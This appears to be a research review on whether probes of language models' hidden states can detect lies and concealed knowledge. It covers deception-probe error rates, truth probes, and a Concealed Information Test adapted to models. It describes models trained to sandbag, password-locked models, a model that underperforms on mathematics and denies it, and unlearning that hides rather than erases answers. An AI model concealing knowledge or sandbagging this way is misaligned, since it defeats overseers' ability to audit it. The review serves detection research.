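A mistake in setting the threshold can greatly change a probe's measured true positive rate. Cooney and colleagues re-ran a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its reported true positive rate was at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. The released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all responses, but the probe classified each response by its average score. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the true positive rate fell to 73.2%.

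If half of all denials are false, an unflagged denial would have a 4% chance of being false at the reported rates and a 21% chance at the corrected rate.

Small test sets add to the uncertainty. To show with 95% confidence that a check misses fewer than 5% of lies, a developer would need to test it on at least 59 independent, verified lies, even if it caught every one.

### Weak and strong hopes

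How reliable a check needs to be depends on its purpose. Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one useful signal among several. It may even respond to something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, as long as this helps auditors decide where to look. The strong hope is that a detector can support high-confidence claims about belief, such as a probability of at least 95% that a model does not believe it has a particular goal.

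They see arguments for pursuing each. Auditors ultimately want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes, and a model could have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it. But the most dangerous plans may require a model to be aware of its goal across many conversations. A single harmful action might be a mistake that won't recur, while evidence that the model had a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again.

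The weak hope can hold even if some premises fail. A probe that tracks only a correlate of concealment can still help direct extra testing to the right questions, even if its error rates are known only approximately. The strong hope needs all six premises. In the example above, the 21% chance that an unflagged denial is false rules out a 95% claim even if every other premise holds. In capability testing, a developer relying on the weak hope would use a probe to choose which low scores to investigate, while one relying on the strong hope could accept a low score as evidence of inability.

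Cooney and colleagues also sketch the argument needed to support a strong claim. It combines the detector's miss rate on verified lies with assumptions about how well that rate carries over to deployment. They don't expect anyone to be able to make this argument with high confidence yet. In their tests, most of their detectors did much worse on trained lying than on prompted lying, and they concluded that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

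### The circularity of belief verification

To measure how often a detector misses lies, researchers need statements they know to be lies, so they have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Showing this is itself a form of lie detection. As Cooney and colleagues point out, researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose in at least one setting. A detector could catch every lie in such a test and still miss the ones that no current method can expose.

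The method of verification can also favour a particular detector. Cooney and colleagues confirmed their models' beliefs mainly by reading the models' written reasoning, which gave an advantage to the detector that read the same reasoning. Smith and colleagues describe a related problem that arises when researchers label a reply deceptive only if the model writes down its intention to deceive. They then label all silent deception honest, and a detector could score perfectly by recognising the written intention.

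Cooney and colleagues group the available evidence of belief into three kinds:

- Behavioural evidence comes from what the model says or does elsewhere. A researcher might start its reply with "The answer is" and see how it continues. A longer opening that contains part of the answer could create the belief it was meant to reveal.
- Internal evidence comes from other readouts, which need verifying too.
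- Instillation evidence comes from what developers put into the model through training or a prompt. A model may not fully accept an implausible claim, and Smith and colleagues argue that a trained-in belief needs the same checks as any other.

People usually infer what someone believes from what that person wants and does. If a dog wants food and runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. Smith and colleagues note that this is harder with a language model, because its goals are uncertain and its only actions in a conversation may be the statements being checked. They suggest studying models that act as agents, whose actions might contradict their words.

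When a probe disagrees with a label, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested newer probes on eight models with hidden goals, including the Institute's model that does badly on mathematics in English and denies it. The AUC was at least 0.90 for five of the models but only 0.63 for the mathematics model. The researchers argue that the probe may be right and the label wrong, because the model may not believe, in that context, that it has the hidden goal. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

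That result fits their explanation, but it also fits another. The example also put something in the conversation for the denial to contradict, and the probe was trained on falsehoods of that kind, so the original reading could still have been a miss. If developers discarded every label that a trusted probe disagreed with, they would never discover the probe's mistakes.

For factual knowledge, developers can avoid part of the circularity. If a model reliably names Galle however they word the question, it knows the answer, because it could not keep producing a name it didn't know. But a model that never names Galle may be hiding the answer. Developers can therefore assign the label "knows" from behaviour alone, but most "lacks" labels assume that the model tried to answer correctly. Questions about events after the model's training avoid that assumption, but they make it harder to match the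 "knows" and "lacks" groups by subject.

### Can a probe define truth?

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe could be right about the truth of every sentence, however well anyone trained it. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's result that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain a complete definition of its own truth. Consider this sentence:

"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

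If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true, and if it outputs TRUE, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. This is a diagonal argument, which refutes a general rule by constructing a case that refers to the rule itself. It applies to any probe that the language can describe, linear or not.

Allowing scores between 0 and 1 solves only the simplest version of the liar paradox. "This sentence is not true" can consistently score 0.5, because its score x must equal 1 − x. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score. Any score below 0.5 makes it true, so it should score 1, and any other score makes it false, so it should score 0.

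Jansma also tried the argument on a real probe, fitted to Qwen3.5-4B with 120 sentences. It correctly classified 94% of 36 new sentences and correctly scored the self-referential sentence "This sentence is written in English", but its scores on the paradoxical sentences were erratic. Jansma presents the experiment only as an illustration. The proof doesn't depend on it, and a probe that gave every paradoxical sentence the same score would still be wrong about them.

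The argument succeeds against a universal truth probe, but an honesty check has to detect what the model believes. Suppose the sentence refers to a belief probe, and the model believes the sentence is false. A correct belief probe outputs FALSE, which makes the sentence true. The model is then mistaken, but the probe has read its belief correctly, so there is no contradiction. An honesty check on ordinary facts, such as who found Neptune, can also leave out such sentences. Jansma agrees that truth probes can help people understand models and notice misbehaviour early.

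A model might believe that Le Verrier discovered Neptune but name Galle to mislead its user. Even a perfect truth probe would pass this reply because it is true, but Hollinsworth and colleagues count such a reply as a knowing falsehood.

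## Does the readout track knowledge or something that goes with it?

An honesty check can find something only if a model's hidden states contain knowledge that its answers leave out. There is evidence that they do, but much of it has simpler explanations. A probe can score well by detecting how famous a subject is, how hard a question looks, or what the model is about to say.

### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

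Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question, they list plausible answers, score each one, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The degree of knowledge, K, is:

```
K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs
```

Suppose the candidates for the Neptune question are two correct answers, "Galle" and "Johann Galle", and three wrong ones, "Le Verrier", "Adams" and "Herschel". If the model's output probabilities rank Le Verrier first, then both versions of Galle, then the other two, the correct answer ranks higher in four of the six pairs, so K is 4/6, or 0.67. If a probe ranks both versions of Galle first, its K is 1. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal scorer gives a clearly higher average K than any scorer that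 uses only output probabilities.

The researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it never came up. The internal scorer was a linear probe trained on other questions of the same four kinds. The external scorers used the probability that the model would generate the answer, with or without an adjustment for length, and the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The probe ranked answers better than the external scorers in all three models, by 40% on average, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

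On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. A developer who labels knowledge by counting correct attempts would mark such a question "lacks" and count the probe's correct reading as a false positive. Nothing suggests that these models were withholding answers, and they had no reason to. Ordinary sampling just failed to produce the correct one.

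*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar gap for numbers. A linear model fitted to hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics, especially less common ones, more accurately than the language model's written answers did. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

In both studies, the readout learned from labelled examples, while the model answered without them. *Inside-Out* also defines hidden knowledge in a way that requires the probe to beat every possible method of using the output probabilities, but it tested only three. A better method might therefore recover some of the hidden knowledge from those probabilities.

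### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a case where the readout mostly tracked something that goes with knowledge. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems. Each problem had premises and a candidate conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the conclusions followed, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, such as an added "not".

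The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on types of argument that were not in the probe's training data.

This looks like a model that knows the answer and won't say it. But before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and here it wrote whichever of YES and NO scored higher. The margin between the two is:

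```
margin = logit(YES) − logit(NO)
answer = YES if margin > 0, otherwise NO
```

Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 7, 6 and 5, and three invalid ones have 5.5, 4 and 3. All six are above zero, so the model answers YES every time. Yet the valid conclusion has the larger margin in eight of the nine valid-invalid pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89. With a cut-off of 4.75 instead of zero, five of the six answers would be right.

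The real model behaved much like this. Its margins had an AUC of 0.887 without a probe or training, but they were centred 4.6 standard deviations above zero. A new cut-off, chosen using other types of argument, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy, to 82%, mainly by moving the margins down to the existing cut-off. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy was lower the further the margins were centred from the cut-off (rank correlation −0.93).

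The probe's advantage also shrank as the model got larger. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the margin reached an AUC of 0.980 and the probe reached 0.989.

An honesty check that compared the probe with the answer would have flagged most of the small model's 600 wrong answers as knowing falsehoods. A bias toward the word YES explains them better. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible causes when a model's answers carry no information:

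| Cause | Probe AUC | Margin AUC | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration: the cut-off is in the wrong place | High | High | A new cut-off or worked examples |
| Misalignment: the output doesn't draw on the information | High | Near 0.5 | Access to hidden states |
| Absence: no probe finds the information | Low | Low | Nothing |

Hidden states are necessary only in the second case. Even there, a high probe score and an uninformative margin don't show that the model is intentionally hiding information, since it can also fail to use information it has.

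### Recalling a fact and getting it right

A probe that predicts which answers are correct may be detecting something that usually comes with correctness. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject, and what it recalls can be wrong.

They divide factual errors, or hallucinations, into two kinds. If a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", the error is unassociated, because nothing about her led to it. If it completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago", the error is associated. Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago often appear together in models' training text.

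To tell the two apart, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They then measured how much the next-word probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They called an error associated if blocking changed the probabilities more than it did on average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 prompts correctly and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

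Associated errors depend on attention to the subject by definition, so that dependence isn't a finding. The researchers therefore also corrupted the hidden states at the subject's name and at the last token, one layer at a time. This strongly affected both correct answers and associated errors but had much less effect on unassociated errors, so the first two seem to come from the same process.

Readouts trained to separate errors from correct answers did well on one kind of error and poorly on the other. These are the AUCs for Llama-3-8B:

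| Readout | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views, which come from outside the model, detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. Much of a probe's success on a mixed set of questions could therefore come from recognising obscure names. The errors it misses also tend to be about famous people and places. Among the most-viewed subjects, 14% of answers were associated errors and 52% were correct, compared with 1% and 5% among the least-viewed.

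The overlap also limits refusal training. After Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also about 30% of questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on questions that had led to associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

These results are more damaging for a probe meant to detect false answers than for one meant to detect beliefs. A model that firmly connects Obama with Chicago may believe he was born there, and a good belief probe should then give "Chicago" the same score as a correct answer. But a developer who uses the probe to decide whether a model has the right answer would be misled. If the model said it didn't know where Obama was born, the developer could conclude that it was hiding an answer when it had only a wrong association.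 The experiment doesn't show what the model believed, because it used one answer per prompt, and *Inside-Out* found cases where a correct answer ranked first internally but the model never gave it.

### How much hidden states add to the output

A model's output already contains many clues about whether its answer is right. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured what hidden states add to them. They first built a baseline from five kinds of information:

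- the answer itself
- its form, such as its length
- its text
- signals from generating it, including token probabilities and agreement between repeated attempts
- the question

A separate classifier scored each kind, and another combined the five scores. The researchers then gave the combining classifier a sixth score, from a probe, and measured the change:

```
gain = AUC(output and hidden states) − AUC(output alone)
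```

They used two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its catalogue number. An answer counts as an error if it contains a catalogue number that doesn't exist. In the second, it answers multiple-choice questions.

| Gain in AUC | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers | 0.0016 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice | 0.0289 | 0.0596 |

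All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. The two for catalogue numbers provide little evidence about hidden states in general, because the baseline left almost no room for improvement. With Qwen, a classifier that saw only the number in the answer already had an AUC of 0.983. The multiple-choice gains are more informative, but they depend on how much of the output goes into the baseline. Llama's gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 when the baseline included the model's full response as well as the text of the option it chose.

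Hidden states can look much more valuable when compared with a simple baseline. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction from 50 questions and used it to choose between possible answers. This method beat the model's own choice by up to 32 percentage points on factual tests, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. But they defined the model's own choice as the answer whose text had the highest probability under the model. That definition can penalise a correct answer for unusual wording, so some of the advantage may come from the baseline's weakness.

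A probe can also get its information from the question. Researchers often contrast easy questions with questions about events after a model's training, which the model can't answer. A probe could then score well by detecting a recent year in the question. To address this, Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, added 153 obscure questions about earlier events, for a total of 784. One was about who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently names someone else. Kazei also trained classifiers on only features of the question, such as its words, subject area and expected difficulty, and counted only what the probe added to the best of them.

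For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe added 2.4 percentage points of accuracy in predicting which answers would be correct. It added 3.0 points on questions about events before the model's cut-off and did 2.5 points worse than the baseline on the obscure questions alone. All three differences were within the noise. But for Llama 3.2 3B, the probe added between 21 and 25 points on two widely used sets of trivia questions, and most of that advantage carried over from one set of questions to another.

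Results from one model family are therefore weak evidence about another. Size doesn't explain the difference, since a larger Qwen model gave nearly the same result as the smaller one. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no similar training. Nobody has tested whether this training causes the difference.

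Llama's large gain was over a baseline that used features of the question. Some of that gain might disappear if the baseline also included the model's output confidence, which accounts for much of what probes usually detect. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the raw signal on average across 14 models.

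None of these models had a reason to hide what it knew. When a model is trying to answer correctly, its output probabilities should be a good guide to what it knows, and a probe adds little. A model that is concealing an answer may give the truth a low probability, so a probe of its hidden states could add much more. The small gains in error detection don't rule that out, but they mean that a study of concealment needs to compare its own probe with the model's output probabilities.

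### Knowing that a problem has no solution, and saying so

A probe can expose concealment only if it reads what a model knows separately from what the model is about to say. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) looked for this separation in seven models, using 313 mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. In one variant, the task is to count the licence plates that can be formed from two different letters and two different digits if "the two letters must be the same". Llama-3.1-8B ignored the contradiction and answered 1,170.

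Two linear probes were trained on hidden states from the models' responses. The knowledge probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the verbalisation probe predicted whether the response treated it as solvable. For the licence plates, the knowledge probe predicted that the problem was unsolvable, but the verbalisation probe predicted that the model would treat it as solvable.

The knowledge probes had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.87, and the verbalisation probes between 0.83 and 0.94. In each model, the directions of the two probes were about 50 to 75 degrees apart (cosines of 0.65 to 0.26).

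An angle of that size doesn't show that two probes measure different things. Kazei used three methods to find a refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B, and the three resulting directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Pushing the hidden states along any of them changed the model's replies in much the same way. A better comparison would be the angle between two knowledge probes trained on different halves of the problems.

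Changing the prompt gives stronger evidence. When Xiros and colleagues told the models that a problem was very likely unsolvable, the models admitted this more often. For Gemma 4 31B on unsolvable problems, the extra sentence reversed only the verbalisation reading in 55% of cases and only the knowledge reading in 8%. The pattern was weaker in the other models. Verbalisation scores also differed more than knowledge scores between responses that invented a solution and those that admitted there was none.

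One would expect these results if the models often recognised that a problem was unsolvable but answered anyway. But the researchers labelled knowledge by whether the problem was solvable, without establishing what each model had concluded. A probe trained on those labels might instead detect contradictory or incomplete wording. Its reading would then stay the same when the prompt changed, because the problem's wording stayed the same. The verbalisation probe has a similar weakness, because it reads hidden states from throughout the response and so may partly detect what the model has already written.

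The researchers also tried steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model runs. This made two Qwen models admit more often that a problem had no solution. Strong, unrestricted steering also made the smaller one reject 60% to 80% of solvable problems, up from about 1%. Steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe's output exceeded 0.5 greatly reduced this side effect. In Gemma and Llama, steering changed the probes' readings but had no detectable effect on how often the models declined to answer. The probes in those two models may therefore read something the models don't use when deciding whether to answer.

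Kazei's steering experiments distinguish the wording of a refusal from what the model knows. Steering Qwen3-1.7B toward refusal made most of its wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals. Forcing it to start with the same words, without changing its hidden states, produced the same proportion of refusals. Steering it away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers, but should have produced more correct answers if the model had been hiding what it knew. Its refusals seem to have been mostly honest, which makes sense because they were all about events after its training.

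### Removing the truth directions

If a model's answers depend on a truth direction, removing that direction should change them. To test this, Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, the models said that 41% to 89% of falsehoods believed at the time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. Truth probes reading the hidden states also scored these falsehoods as more true.

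A standard way to remove a direction is to subtract the part of each hidden state that lies along it. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is:

```
h′ = h − (h · v) v
```

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). A probe along v would now give every statement the same score, so any later computation that relied only on this direction would receive the same input for every statement.

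Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona had raised the share of falsehoods a model called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave the share at about 57%. A probe at the point where the model generates its answer correlated strongly with that answer (0.82 to 0.94) but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. A readout can therefore predict a model's answer accurately even when what it measures contributes little to that answer.

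Marks and Tegmark found that shifting hidden states along a truth direction made a model treat true statements as false and false ones as true. The two results are compatible, because a direction can be enough to change an answer without being necessary for it. The model may have other ways to arrive at the same answer. Ghosh tested only linear probes, so the models could also store what they take to be true in a form that those probes don't capture. Ghosh is more confident about the effect than about the mechanism.

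How much role-play changes the probe's scores is less certain. In Sturgeon and colleagues' main experiments, training a model to speak as Darwin or another historical figure barely changed them. Role-play did increase the scores of falsehoods the figure would have believed relative to comparable ones he would have rejected, so both studies show some effect. A model trained to speak as Darwin said that an invisible substance called the ether carries light, but largely withdrew the claim when the user asked whether it was sure. The higher a statement's probe score, the more likely such models were to defend it when questioned. A probe can therefore help predict behaviour even if the model's answers don't depend on the direction the probe reads.

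If the probe follows the persona, a falsehood told in character can look sincere, and the honesty check will miss it. If the model's answer doesn't depend on the direction the probe reads, further training could change the model's answers without changing the readings, or the reverse.

### The controls a study needs

To claim that a readout tracks knowledge, a study has to rule out other explanations for the readout's high AUC.

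A study should first measure how well a classifier does without access to the model. In the logic experiment, a classifier based on how many words the conclusion shared with the premises had an AUC of 0.76. The probe still reached about 0.90 when the invalid conclusions used almost exactly the same words as the valid ones. Villuri and colleagues also designed a task in which the candidate answer alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to say whether it ends up at a given position. Each false position is the true end point of another ant's path, so a classifier that sees only the position does no better than guessing. On long paths, the probe reached only 0.58. This negative result is useful because a method that finds hidden knowledge in every task is probably detecting something else.

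A study should also report how well the model's token probabilities and the text of its answers predict the labels, and how much the probe adds. When models wrote free-form answers, Villuri and colleagues found that ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. They also found that rough rules for marking answers right or wrong could create an apparent signal that persisted on new data. Testing a probe on a second set of questions doesn't rule this out if the same marking errors occur there.

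Another model's hidden states can serve as a control. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. On standard tests, the model's own states gave no advantage. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right, so either set of hidden states can show which questions are easy. Researchers who claim to read what a particular model knows should include questions that some models get right and others get wrong.

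A lucky choice of layer can also inflate a result, as can related questions that appear in both the training and test data. Villuri and colleagues therefore did not use the types of argument in their test set for training or for choosing the layer. Researchers should also report results for associated and unassociated errors separately, since a good average can hide near-failure on famous subjects.

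To show that the model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to intervene, for example by steering along the probe's direction or removing it. They should repeat the intervention with random directions of the same size, because any large enough disturbance can change what a model writes. If intervening on the probe's direction doesn't change the answers, the probe may still be a useful indicator, but researchers can't claim to have found what the model relies on.

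A probe that reads only what the model is about to say would give the same score to every "I don't know". To check honesty, the study therefore also has to collect identical denials from both models that have the answer and models that lack it, and show that the readout can tell them apart.

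## Can a readout tell a hidden answer from a missing one?

Dingeto made this comparison with multiple-choice questions, adapting a method that psychologists developed to find out what people recognise.

### The Concealed Information Test

Polygraph examiners in the United States usually ask suspects directly whether they committed a crime. But no bodily response is specific to lying, and the question can alarm an innocent suspect as much as a guilty one. The Concealed Information Test is designed to detect recognition instead. For example, an examiner asks what the thief stole and reads out several plausible items, only one of which is correct. People respond more strongly to things that are significant to them, for instance by sweating slightly more, so a suspect who knows what was stolen should respond most to the correct item. A suspect who doesn't know has no reason to respond to that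 item more than to the others.

An innocent suspect has a one in five chance of responding most to the true item on a question with five options, but only a one in 15,625 chance of doing so on six questions in a row. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) describes an early experiment in which the psychologist David Lykken had volunteers commit mock crimes. The test detected 88% of the guilty participants and classified none of the innocent ones as guilty.

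Results from real investigations were worse. In two studies of Israeli police cases, the test missed 42% and 20% of the guilty suspects, though it wrongly classified only 2% and 5% of the innocent as guilty. The examiners had asked each suspect only roughly two questions, which may explain some of the misses. Forgetting can also cause misses. When researchers tested people a week or two after a mock crime, some minor details, such as a picture on the wall, no longer drew a response.

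A strong response can also mislead. *It's a match!?* (Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, 2019) points out that the test shows that someone recognises a detail, but not where they learned it. An innocent person may have read it in the news.

### How the Probe of Internal Recognition works

Dingeto's Probe of Internal Recognition applies the same idea to a model's hidden states. The model processes a question with its answer options, and the researcher records the hidden state at the last token of each option. In the formulas below, x is one of these hidden states:

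```
w   = average over known questions of [ x(correct option) − average x(wrong options) ]
r_j = x_j · w
recognised option = the option with the largest r_j
D   = largest r_j − r of the option the model chose
```

The item-contrast direction, w, points from wrong options toward correct ones. It is fitted on questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. Because w compares options within the same question, anything the options share, such as the subject, cancels out. Projecting each option's hidden state onto w gives that option's score, r. The divergence score, D, is zero if the model chooses the option it recognises and large if it strongly recognises a different one.

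Suppose two models both answer "Le Verrier" to the Neptune question, with these made-up scores:

| Option | Model that hides the answer | Model that lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Urbain Le Verrier | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Johann Galle | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| John Couch Adams | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| William Herschel | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the model that hides the answer, Galle scores highest and D is 3.1 − 1.2 = 1.9. In the other model, Adams scores highest, but D is only 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3. A threshold of 1 would flag only the model that hides the answer.

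Dingeto computes D by fitting the direction on an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it learned to conceal, and applying it unchanged to the later model. This makes the detector a frozen probe, which an auditor can't use without the earlier checkpoint.

Recognising an answer is easier than producing it. A model that picks out Galle from four names might be unable to name him without the list, so a high recognition score doesn't prove that the model lied when it answered an open question with "I don't know".

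### Recognition under concealment and after unlearning

Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The readout recovered the hidden answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. On questions the models couldn't answer, it picked the correct option at a rate of 0.28 to 0.40. That rate is the unknown-item baseline, the level to expect when there is no knowledge to read.

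If such a test has only two options, a probe could do well by reading the lying model's answer and choosing the other one. One probe scored 0.985 this way on a two-option task, but its score fell to chance when Dingeto fitted it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The item-contrast readout passed the same test.

It also worked on models that had learned to conceal through training:

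| Model | Recognition | Unknown-item baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to sandbag unless it sees a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Password-locked | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| gemma-2-9b after unlearning with RMU | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Other researchers had built the password-locked and circuit-broken models. The password-locked model shows its ability only when the prompt contains a password, and circuit-breaking is training that disrupts the internal processing behind unwanted answers. The model that imitates a weaker one is the most natural case of sandbagging in the table. Its score was much lower than the other sandbaggers' scores, though the estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.74.

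RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes a model's hidden states toward random targets when the model processes material it is meant to forget. In gemma-2-9b, recognition fell from 0.85 before unlearning to 0.39 afterwards, with an interval that overlaps the baseline. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.85 to 0.36 with RMU and to 0.38 with NPO (negative preference optimisation), which trains a model to avoid its original answers.

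Dingeto interprets this as the difference between concealment and erasure, and tells them apart without the readout. If a prompt, password or trigger brings the answer back, the model was concealing it. If none does, Dingeto counts the answer as erased, but accepts that light retraining might restore some of it.

But recognition can also fall in subjects that unlearning didn't target. When Dingeto trained a model to unlearn only cybersecurity, recognition on cybersecurity questions fell to 0.34, below the baseline of 0.42, but it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. Either the training damaged the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry, or it made that knowledge harder to read.

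### Flagging hidden answers

A detector has to separate wrong answers that hide knowledge from wrong answers that reflect ignorance. These are the AUCs for the divergence score, for a detector that uses only the model's output behaviour, and for the two together:

| Model | Divergence score | Output behaviour | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to sandbag unless it sees a trigger | 0.718 | 0.645 | not reported |
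| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

On the circuit-broken model, the divergence score did no better than the output alone. The two models built by others hide answers by giving wrong ones with low confidence, and this already shows in the output.

Hidden states helped more when a model concealed its knowledge confidently. When gemma-2-9b was told to conceal what it knew, detection from its output fell from an AUC of 0.99 to 0.68 as its wrong answers became more confident, while detection from its hidden states stayed near 0.95. This test compared concealed answers with honest answers to the same questions, so it doesn't show how well either detector separates concealment from ignorance.

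To test whether the model uses what the readout measures, Dingeto added the recognition direction to the hidden states at a wrong option. This made gemma-2-9b choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction that promotes the option's letter in the output had no effect. The recognition direction can influence an answer, but Dingeto did not show that the model needs it to answer.

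The readout also works when a question has no answer options. Dingeto sampled answers to trivia questions from the model, with and without encouragement to answer correctly, and used the different answers as options. On an honest model, the readout picked the correct one with 0.71 accuracy, compared with 0.42 for guessing and 0.56 for taking the model's most consistent answer. On a model trained to sandbag, it reached 0.74, but a classifier given only the text reached 0.68.

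The divergence score doesn't work well in this setting, because some sampled answer always looks familiar. Dingeto instead used the highest recognition score for each question, which separated hidden answers from missing ones with an AUC of 0.776. The free-form detector was tested on one model, and several other results, including the clearest unlearning result, come from a single training run.

### Recovering answers after unlearning

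In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion about unlearning. They found that a model's hidden states still contained much of the material it was supposed to have forgotten.

Their readout generates an answer instead of choosing one. A model's output layer normally turns its final hidden state into scores for the next token. The researchers gave each layer of an unlearned model its own copy of the output layer, and trained each copy to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested on the other 20%.

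One question from a set based on news articles asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The answer is 2005. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but a decoder trained on layer 28 produced 2005. Across fictional biographies, news and hazardous biology, the decoders generally recovered more information than the models' outputs contained.

The paper also proves that a model's output can hide information its hidden states contain. The output layer computes:

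```
logits = W h + b
```

If moving h along some direction v adds the same amount to every logit, the output probabilities don't change. For example, with two possible tokens, logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 7 and 6. The model could therefore store the year along v without affecting its output. If the logits change slightly unevenly, by at most ε per unit of movement after subtracting the common change, the output contains information of at most ε² times the variance of the signal along v. This proves that a model can suppress an answer without erasing it, but not that RMU or NPO has this effect.

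In some of the experiments, unlearning did not stop the models from giving the answers. On factual questions about the news articles, their ordinary outputs scored 64 before unlearning and between 39 and 53 after unlearning with existing methods. The hazardous biology results are stronger evidence of hidden knowledge, because three of the four methods brought the output score close to zero while the decoders still recovered substantial content.

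### Why the two studies disagree

The studies used different readouts and mostly different tests.

| | Dingeto | Reisizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | One direction shared by all questions | A trained decoder at each layer |
| Task | Recognise the answer among options | Write the answer |
| Unlearning tests | WMDP: hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | TOFU: fictional authors; MUSE-News: news articles; WMDP biology |
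| Unlearning methods | RMU and NPO | RMU, NPO, GradDiff, SimNPO, SURE and SAM |
| Main comparison | Questions the model couldn't answer | The model's ordinary output |

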